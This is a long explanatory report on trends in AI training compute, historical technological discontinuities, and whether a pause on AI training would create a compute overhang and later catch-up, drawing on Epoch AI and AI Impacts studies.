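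Cottier and colleagues projected that a training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's, they would have reached that level in the spring of 2026. In 2024, Amodei claimed that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on one run that year, which was probably too early.

These figures leave out the cost of experiments and staff. For four well-known models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. They assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. That range now looks low for a leading developer, since final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

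### Why the largest run has become a poorer guide

Until about 2024, the largest training runs usually produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-5 probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached almost the same figure by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

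The main reason was a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training.

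OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it used a smaller one. Epoch AI thinks the larger model would have required more experiments and more work on training problems than OpenAI had time for, with competitors close behind.

Savings of this kind are temporary. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months. After that, further growth in reinforcement learning would require nearly proportional growth in the compute for the whole training run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that training compute would return to its earlier trend and that GPT-6 would probably use more of it than GPT-4.5.

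Outsiders cannot easily check that prediction, because no public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed model released in 2026. If training compute had grown four to five times a year since Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 80 days at 25 percent utilization, so a run of that size was possible by November.

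It has also become harder to decide what to count as a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model benefits from compute that its own training run does not include. AlphaGo Zero raised a similar problem years earlier, since most of its compute went into simulating games. A developer's total research compute is now a better baseline than its largest training run for judging whether it has received an influx, since the two probably moved in opposite directions at OpenAI in 2025.

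### Past jumps in the series

Late 2015 is the best candidate for a past jump in training compute. Sevilla and colleagues identified a separate group of large models, beginning with AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend implied. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals three to five years of growth. They think large companies made the jump possible by spending far more than anyone had before. But they chose the models by eye and fitted a statistical threshold afterward, and they say they are not confident that the group is distinct.

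Epoch AI tested the question again in 2024 with more data. It compared steady exponential growth with a curve that bends once, a curve that breaks and restarts at a different level, and a curve that keeps accelerating. None of the alternatives fitted notable models as a whole reliably better than steady growth. For the ten largest models at any time, both the bend and the break fitted better than steady growth in every resampled dataset.

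The break fits best when AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are included, but the bend fits slightly better when they are left out. The best-fitting date for the break is mid-2018, nearly three years after the jump that Sevilla and colleagues reported. Growth among the largest models probably slowed in the second half of the 2010s, but the evidence for a sudden jump comes mostly from a few game-playing systems built by one laboratory.

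Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that compute was plentiful relative to the size of experiments between 2010 and 2018. Researchers learned that larger models worked better and quickly moved to larger clusters of existing chips. Above roughly 10²² FLOP they needed purpose-built clusters, and growth in training compute slowed. If this explanation is right, unused compute led to several years of fast growth rather than a single leap, with training compute for the largest models growing about sevenfold a year up to 2020.

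Individual developers increase training compute in large steps. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or about three years of fourfold annual growth. But GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, so the step only kept OpenAI on trend. Other developers released models in between, such as Google's PaLM, that used intermediate amounts of compute. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked an acceleration at Google.

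### What could slow the growth

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training runs can outgrow supply for a while if they last longer and leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits. Epoch AI calculates that once developers reach those limits, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. Spending could grow that fast from about $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

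Investors may hold back before then. Epoch AI argues that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so each round of evidence arrives later. Epoch AI estimated that this could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their compute to training.

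That projection assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would grow 2.2 times a year. OpenAI has since planned to triple it in 2026, so the slowdown in spending had not begun by then. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a later slowdown that depends on revenue. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029 unless there is a transformative commercial success. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

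In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If error falls as a power of compute, the exponent is about −0.05, and ten times the compute removes only 11 percent of the error. If compute grew fivefold each year, halving the error would take almost nine years. Developers have so far supplied the compute needed, but each halving costs vastly more than the last.

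In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord predicted a small slowdown in capability progress that year and an "appreciable" one from 2027. He thought compute for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that developers could afford about another tenfold increase because GPT-4.5 had already used ten times more compute. After that, further progress would require much larger budgets. If returns did weaken, companies would also have less reason to buy compute.

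His argument depends on how closely a model's error rate tracks its value to customers, who so far have spent much more than the fall in error would suggest. If revenue keeps rising faster than the cost of compute, as Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026, developers can afford to keep adding compute for years even if it reduces error only slightly.

Investors became less certain of this in the autumn of 2026. By November 19, the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, had fallen more than 11 percent since early October. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes heavy selling of AI-related shares amid worries about a bubble and whether AI spending would pay off. Technology shares also fell after the midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to restrict the industry.

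Yet Anthropic raised more than $100 billion that same week, at a price above its target range, and its shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day. The new money exceeds the $70 billion in commitments due within a year, so a weak market is unlikely to force Anthropic to cut its compute soon. It may still choose to slow down, as Amodei said at the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. OpenAI is more exposed to a long fall in share prices because it still needs outside money and has postponed its own listing.

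## What counts as a discontinuity, and how rare they are

In late 2015, the largest training runs may have moved three to five years ahead of their trend. To judge whether capability has ever moved ahead in the same way, or would after an influx of compute, we need a way to measure the size of a jump. AI Impacts devised one and used it to study how often progress has jumped in the history of technology, from pyramids to superconductors.

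### How to measure a jump

In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have brought the same improvement. The group's main study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), also subtracts the time since the previous record:

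size in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose the old record was 600, set five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is 200 higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential growth, the calculation uses logarithms. If something normally doubles every year and then improves eightfold in one year, it has made three years of progress in one, so the discontinuity is two years.

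AI Impacts counted an advance as a discontinuity if it put progress at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, and as a large one if it reached a hundred years. It called a discontinuity robust if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell outside any plausible continuation of it.

### What the definition leaves out

Fast growth alone is not a discontinuity. If the compute used in the largest training run normally grows fivefold each year, another fivefold increase is on trend. Growth can even accelerate without a jump, as long as each step is only slightly bigger than the last. AI Impacts makes this point about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but adds that such growth could become so fast that people would experience it as a jump.

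A lasting change of slope also differs from a discontinuity. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and one model adds 50 points at once, the score is immediately five years ahead, and it stays five years ahead if the old growth rate resumes. If growth instead speeds up to 20 points a year, no single model stands out, but after five years the score is also five years ahead of the old line, and the gap keeps widening. The printing press seems to have had the second kind of effect, since the output of books in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before it and every 43 years afterward.

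Discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress is likely to follow.

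AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of a new thing. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which by the formula is infinitely many years of progress. This happens once with every invention and is rarely important. AI Impacts argues that if a new ability did matter, some older and broader measure would jump too. For instance, an AI system with a new skill that transformed the economy should also cause a jump in the profit a company can make from given resources.

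### How the metric and the trend line change the answer

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried a 140-character message at a speed about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so it didn't shorten the delivery time of messages longer than about 1,400 words, which still travelled faster by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given explosive effect.

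The choice of trend line can matter as much. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the late 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The ship was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' sizes fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve that rises ever more steeply toward a particular date, here the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, and none of the warships was more than ten years ahead.

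The disagreement over land speed records is smaller but of the same kind. Fitting a single straight line to all the records gives no discontinuities of ten years or more, while fitting several lines to follow the changes in pace gives four, of 12 to 25 years. Anyone who claims that AI has jumped, or will jump, therefore needs to specify the metric and the trend line.

### The historical record

AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts, and turned some of these into 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found a discontinuity of more than ten years in 20 of the trends and one of more than a hundred years in 15. Many of the 88 discontinuities it found came from trends too short or too noisy for a departure to be surprising. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14, which fell in 12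 of the 38 trends.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | An engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | First cable had failed within weeks |
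| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Weapon built to frighten a city |
| First nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Busy crossing, new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy, huge project |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
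| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

The flight and the missile show how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count toward the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. She thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump as well.

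An influx of compute would have more in common with the Great Eastern and the Paris Gun, which resulted largely from decisions to build something much bigger or more extreme than before. Grace suggests that guns with the Paris Gun's range had been feasible for some time but not worth building. By many measures, it took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the Great Eastern, but it never filled its holds, and its owners ran it at a loss for years before selling it.

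Across its whole sample, AI Impacts found more discontinuities in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in product performance, which is closer to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton a person can clean in a day. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six performance trends averaged 0.3, none of them large. The size of a training run is a feature in this sense, and capability is closer to performance, so a jump in compute is more likely than a jump in what AI can do. Six performance trends are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

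For this study, AI Impacts looked for trends it thought might contain jumps, so it treats the results as a "loose upper bound" on how common discontinuities are. A random sample of trends would probably contain fewer, although AI Impacts may also have missed some because it followed certain trends for only part of their history. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any given year, or about 1 percent over ten years. Such jumps nevertheless accounted for 14 percent of all progress in the average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought.

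Before the investigation was complete, AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" and said it had seen no argument that justified expecting a large discontinuity in AI. The later count somewhat weakens the first claim but does not affect the second, which depends on whether AI is a special case. People who expect a jump usually point to spare hardware or self-improving AI.

Two of the 38 trends came from AI, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. In image recognition, AlexNet was at most a few years ahead of the trend, which had only two earlier years of data. The other trend, computer chess, has a much longer record and one conspicuous step.

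### A small influx in computer chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated chess programs in Elo points, the scale used for human players, from thousands of games the programs played against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) describes fairly smooth progress of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Then the top rating rose by about 300 points at once, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from an earlier Rybka.

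AI Impacts' page on AGI dates this step to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to 2008 and calls it a four-year discontinuity. The later date is correct, because the old Rybka still led the list at the end of 2007. Both sizes fit a trend that starts in 1984 and gains 57 points a year. At that rate, the step equals 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 years after subtracting the year that passed.

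In 2008 the SSDF also replaced its test computers, after critics complained that they were too slow. The new ones had twice the clock speed, four processor cores instead of one and a 64-bit operating system. Since the leading program and the hardware changed together, the list of record holders cannot show which was responsible, but the SSDF also ran Deep Rybka 3 on an old machine. ChessBase, a chess software company, published the results:

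| Program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | Old | 2925 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Old | 3066 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | New | 3227 |

The better program added 141 points on the same computer, and the better computer added another 161. The split is uncertain because Deep Rybka 3 played only 190 games on the old machine, so its rating there could be off by about 50 points. Other programs also gained from the new hardware, Fritz 11 by 166 points and Deep Shredder 11 by 130, and the average gain across the list was 120. Two other rating lists showed a large jump when the new Rybka arrived, even though their hardware had not changed. Faster computers therefore explain roughly 40 to 55 percent of the step.

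The hardware gain of 120 to 161 points equals 2.4 to 3.2 years of progress at the old rate. It required about eight times as much raw processing power, counting only clock speed and cores. In this small case, an influx of compute moved a measure of AI performance ahead of its trend. The extra compute was inference compute, which the programs used to search more moves during play, so the case provides little evidence about larger training runs.

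The influx also happened only on the SSDF's own machines. Every program that led the list from 2001 to 2007 ran on the same type of computer, while shops sold faster ones every year. A chess player who kept buying new hardware would have seen several smaller gains. Over those years the top rating on the list rose by only 38 points a year, compared with 55 a year between 1985 and 2001. After the step it barely moved for five years, and by 2013 it was about as high as if it had grown steadily by 50 points a year since 2007, so the step was partly a delayed return to the trend.

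### Jumps and slopes in AI since 2021

The nearest equivalent of a chess rating for today's general-purpose models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. A model 5 points above the later trend is four months ahead of it.

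A ten-year discontinuity, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would now be 150 points on the index. Epoch AI's two rates imply that the best score rose by only about 40 points between December 2021, when its data begins, and November 2025. The historical base rate therefore covers jumps far bigger than the index's entire recorded rise. It doesn't measure how often a technology gets one or two years ahead of its trend, which could still matter a great deal in AI.

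The two largest steps between record holders were about six points each and came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December. Six points equal nine months of progress on the earlier trend and just under five months on the later one. Because o1 followed o1-preview by about three months, it was about six months ahead of the earlier trend and two months ahead of the later one. Together the two models added 12 points, which equal 18 months of progress on the earlier trend and just under ten on the later one. Subtracting the three months between the models puts the pair at most 15 months ahead on the earlier trend and less than seven on the later one. The pair's true lead is smaller, since some time also passed between the previous record and o1-preview.

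The earlier trend is the fairer baseline for a forecaster in the summer of 2024, who could not have known that growth had sped up. In hindsight, most of that apparent lead was the start of faster growth. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and that range is wider than either of the two steps.

Epoch AI's finding of faster growth after April 2024 is a change of slope. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and for those three, two separate straight lines predicted best. One of the three was the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its growth sped up by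 40 percent in October 2024, six months later than the ECI's.

The two dates differ, which is a reason not to rely much on either. An acceleration in April is also hard to attribute to reasoning models, because o1-preview only became available five months later. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier slope is uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break in the line.

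Even so, a change of slope can matter more than the largest step so far, even if no single model makes a large jump. When the best score rises 15 points a year instead of 8, it gains 7 points a year on the old trend line. If that pace continued until November 2026, the best score was then about 18 points above the old line, or more than two years ahead of it.

The slope may since have changed again, at least at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on November 5, 2026 that progress there had about doubled. METR based the estimate partly on unreleased models, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. If the best models everywhere began to gain 30 points a year, a six-point step would equal less than two and a half months of progress.

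## Compute overhang and the end of a pause

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think AI is different. One common reason is compute overhang, meaning compute that developers could quickly use for AI but haven't yet. People apply the term to at least four situations, and an argument about one often fails for another.

### Four meanings of the term

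In the oldest sense of the term, a compute overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI system when developers finish the software. Luke Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about overhang in this sense. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts it with a world where the software comes first and the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful systems remain rare.

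*Cruxes for overhang*, written by Zach Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, defines the term differently. It says there is an overhang when leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, especially through larger training runs, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. It suggests measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could soon do one with 5 × 10²⁷, the overhang is one order of magnitude.

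Other writers use the term for the possibility that the world already has enough chips for human-level AI and lacks only one or a few insights about how to use them. In AI policy debates, the term has a fourth meaning, in which chips keep improving while a law or agreement restricts training, and developers use them all at once when the restriction ends.

| Meaning | What is spare | What would put it to use |
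|---|---|---|
| Hardware for copies | Chips that could run a new system | Developers finish the software |
| Room for larger training runs | Chips or money beyond what the largest run uses | A developer decides to scale up |
| Hardware waiting for an insight | Chips that current methods use poorly | Someone finds a much better method |
| Hardware built up during a pause | Chips added while training is restricted | The restriction ends |

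### How many copies a training cluster could run

A cluster that has trained a model can then run a great many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of those operations go into predicting the token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. Generating a token takes only the two. Training on D tokens therefore costs about as much as generating 3D tokens, which gives

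copies = 3D ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens for 100 days. In another 100 days, the same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, it could run about 100,000 copies. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model increases the compute needed for training and generation by the same factor.

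The real number could differ a lot. Chips often work less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they have to wait for the model's parameters to arrive from memory. At a fifth of training efficiency, the cluster could run only about 21,000 copies. Long documents would lower the number further, since each new token takes more computation when there is a lot of earlier text to consider.

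Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would increase the number of copies. If it took as much compute as pre-training and both had to finish within the same 100 days, the developer would need a cluster twice as large, which could run twice as many copies.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much useful work they do. A model generating fifty tokens a second produces more than 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone writes. But if it needs a thousand attempts to complete a task, 100,000 copies complete only as many tasks as 100 copies that succeed on the first try.

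Clusters that train larger models can also run more copies of them once training ends. A commenter on AI Impacts' post points out that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train, because it also needs more training data, but only three times as much to run. If developers kept scaling models and data together, the cluster used for a training run with 100 times as much compute could run about ten times as many copies of the resulting model.

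### Whether copies can start a jump

In its page on discontinuous progress, AI Impacts argues that copying software can make a jump larger but cannot start one. Almost any software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, yet new software rarely causes a jump, because it usually replaces something slightly worse that already ran on just as many machines. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers that already had a player nearly as good.

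The same happens when a developer releases a model today, as chips that served the old model switch to the new one. If 100,000 copies of a model that completes 63 percent of its tasks replace 100,000 copies of one that completes 60 percent, total work done rises by 5 percent. AI Impacts accepts that human-level software would spread very fast if it appeared while existing software was far behind. But the software would then already be a jump in capability, and running many copies would only multiply its effect.

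This reply depends on the earlier software being only slightly worse. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes cases where it would be much worse, because a system may need all its parts before it does anything useful. For example, 99 percent of the work on whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, would probably give far less than 99 percent of the ability. With spare hardware, the first complete system could run as many cheap copies, run faster than a person, or grow larger.

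Crossing a threshold in usefulness could have a similar effect without any jump in the technology. If people have to check everything a model does, the number of checkers limits how many copies are worth running. A slightly more reliable model that could work alone would remove that limit, and the number of useful copies might rise from thousands to millions.

AI Impacts has a general reply to arguments that AI capability will jump when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled just over 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be very expensive and buyers would gain little. AI developers could likewise reach a threshold early by using much more compute for each task. The first copies able to work alone would be few and expensive, and their number would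 grow as the cost fell. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

So far, new models have mostly fit AI Impacts' description. The largest increases in the best ECI score equaled less than five months of progress at the recent pace, and the new models ran mainly on hardware that was already serving older ones. This pattern would break if adding the last missing part of a system made a great difference, but nobody has shown that human-level AI works that way.

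### Hardware waiting for an insight

The claim that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists is hard to assess on its own, because the amount needed depends on the software. It could range from very little, with good enough methods, to more than all the world's chips, with today's methods. Anyone who predicts a jump in capability on this basis has to argue that a particular improvement in methods is achievable soon and would save an enormous amount of compute.

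AI Impacts lists reasons people give for thinking intelligence has a simple underlying method. For example, evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental steps needed to play Go might be most of those needed for other intellectual work. AI Impacts finds this a weak argument for a jump in capability, because large discontinuities have been rare even though people have discovered many simple things.

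In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the size of the last breakthrough before human-level AI depends on how many are still needed. The paper counts three major approaches in the history of AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. If human-level AI needs about as many again, each will probably bring a modest improvement, but if it needs only a few, the last could bring a very large one. The model's builders had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough, so these counts can be used to illustrate the disagreement but not to resolve it.

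Epoch AI estimates that the training methods behind the reasoning models of 2024 cut the necessary pre-training compute roughly tenfold. Yet the first two such models together put the best ECI score at most 15 months ahead of its earlier trend. An insight that gave a jump of ten years would have to save far more compute, or produce abilities that more compute could not provide.

### Two models of a pause

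Suppose a law stops all progress in AI capability for two years and then ends overnight. Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what could follow. In the catch-up model, capability quickly returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the resumption model, progress restarts at its old rate, so capability stays two years behind.

The table applies both models to the ECI, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year. It starts from a hypothetical best score of 160 and assumes that a full catch-up takes six months.

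| Time since the pause began | No pause | Full catch-up | Resumption at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 1 year | 175 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 years (pause ends) | 190 | 160 | 160 |
| 2.5 years | 197.5 | 197.5 | 167.5 |
| 4 years | 220 | 220 | 190 |

Under full catch-up, the score rises 37.5 points in six months, five times the normal pace, but only returns to the old trend. AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity takes the years of past progress that a jump represents and subtracts the years since the previous record. Here both are two and a half years, so the result is zero. Unused chip time cannot be stored, so two years of waiting do not give a developer more computing power than it would otherwise have had. To push capability above the old trend, developers would need something extra, such as money saved during the pause and spent on compute all at once.

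A catch-up could still be dangerous because of its speed. The score would rise from 175 to 190 in about ten weeks instead of a year, leaving little time to study models at each level, though no level would arrive earlier than it would without the pause. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable for safety work when models are close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to study and know more about what they face. He leaves open how much safety work depends on having powerful models, which affects how much people could achieve during the pause.

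The two models also have different consequences for a developer that pauses alone. The developer keeps its lead over competitors if it can catch up fully afterwards, but loses a month of that lead for every month it pauses if it can only resume at the old rate.

### How much a developer could catch up

Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. Effective compute gives a rough way to estimate where. Suppose again that a developer's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from chips and threefold from algorithms. Suppose also that capability rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, and that chips keep arriving at the normal rate during a two-year pause.

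If the law bans all AI research, algorithms do not improve during the pause, but the developer ends it with 16 times as many chips. Normal progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 12 each year, so 16 times the compute equals about 1.1 years of progress (12^1.1 ≈ 16). Capability therefore jumps by 1.1 years of progress when the ban ends, but remains 0.9 years behind where it would have been without the ban.

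Under a cap on the size of training runs, by contrast, researchers can keep improving algorithms, and a ninefold gain in efficiency brings 0.9 years of progress during the pause. When the cap ends, the additional chips supply the other 1.1 years, so capability returns to its old trend. The jump at the end is about 17 points on the ECI in both cases.

Both estimates are probably too high because they are based on a developer moving straight to a run 16 times as large as any before it, without experience from smaller steps. Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress leads to further progress. Better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investors and skilled staff, and produce useful data about how people use them. A developer that releases no better models for two years loses part of each benefit, and would find it harder to pay for four times as many chips each year.

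A cap might have the opposite effect if researchers who could not work on larger runs found better algorithms instead. Stein-Perlman doubts this would help much, partly because some algorithmic improvements only appear or become useful at larger scales. The compute freed from the largest runs would not add much either, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

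Whether and how the restriction ends also matters. If it holds indefinitely, developers never use the overhang. But it could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it because another country's progress alarms it. Companies might also evade it, which becomes easier as computing power spreads and more organizations can carry out a training run above a given size.

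Stein-Perlman suggests that lawmakers plan the end of a pause from its start, for instance by setting a ceiling that rises gradually. A ceiling that doubled every three months would spread the 16-fold increase over a year. If algorithms kept improving at their normal rate, capability would rise about 1.6 times as fast as usual during that year. In the full catch-up described above, it would rise five times as fast for six months.

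### Overhang in other technologies

If pauses usually led to rapid catch-up, the history of technology should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in a database of 135 entries, most with costs and production over time, and in the group's 21 case studies of discontinuities. He examined several hundred graphs for a clear trend followed by a pause and then fast growth back toward the trend.

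Heninger found no good example of an overhang. For a case to count, something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to cause the pause. An important input, like engines for cars or chips for AI, also had to keep improving during the pause and drive the later growth.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines kept improving during the pause, and jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after an airliner that used them entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause. Heninger notes that few people put much money into land speed records. If the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car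 earlier and made progress smoother.

The graph of optical cable performance looks most like a catch-up, with a steady trend, a pause, and then fast growth back to the trend. But the cause was technical, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, while most generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as engineers exhausted one design and found another. These cases are some evidence of what a new method can do, but they don't show what happens when a legal pause on a technology ends.

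Prohibition in the United States is a closer analogy for a legal pause. It banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that the price suddenly fell.

Readers discussing Heninger's study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, online suggested that the size of the US Navy between the world wars may have followed a partly similar pattern, but the discussion did not overturn the study's conclusion. The navies of the other great powers did not follow the pattern, and the size of a navy depends more on the international situation than on shipbuilding technology.

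Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. One is that temporary restrictions tend to last, because the groups that won them still have influence when the restrictions are due to expire. Another is that some rules usually remain even when a ban ends. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the next year.

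A ban also discourages investors and students, and skilled people who leave a field take longer to return than money does. The third explanation is that a pause in AI would probably slow the development of the chips it uses, because AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's AI chips. Jet engines, by contrast, improved regardless of what happened to record-breaking cars, because those cars were a tiny part of the engines' market.

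Nuclear power is an example of how people think about pauses in other fields. Reactors in the United States were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules pushed costs up. Supporters of nuclear power argue that lighter rules could cut construction costs tenfold, returning them to 1960s levels. They do not expect costs to fall to the far lower level they would have reached by now if the old trend had continued.

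Heninger concludes that an overhang after a pause in AI is possible but should not be the default expectation. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the pause ended at all. His search was informal, and many of the graphs had no clear trend, so he could easily have missed a partial catch-up. The search provides reasonable evidence that full catch-up is uncommon, but AI may depend more heavily on its main input than the technologies he studied did on theirs.

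### Whether compute keeps growing during a pause

A reader made that objection on AI Impacts' website. Progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so banning that research stops progress. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier research stops.

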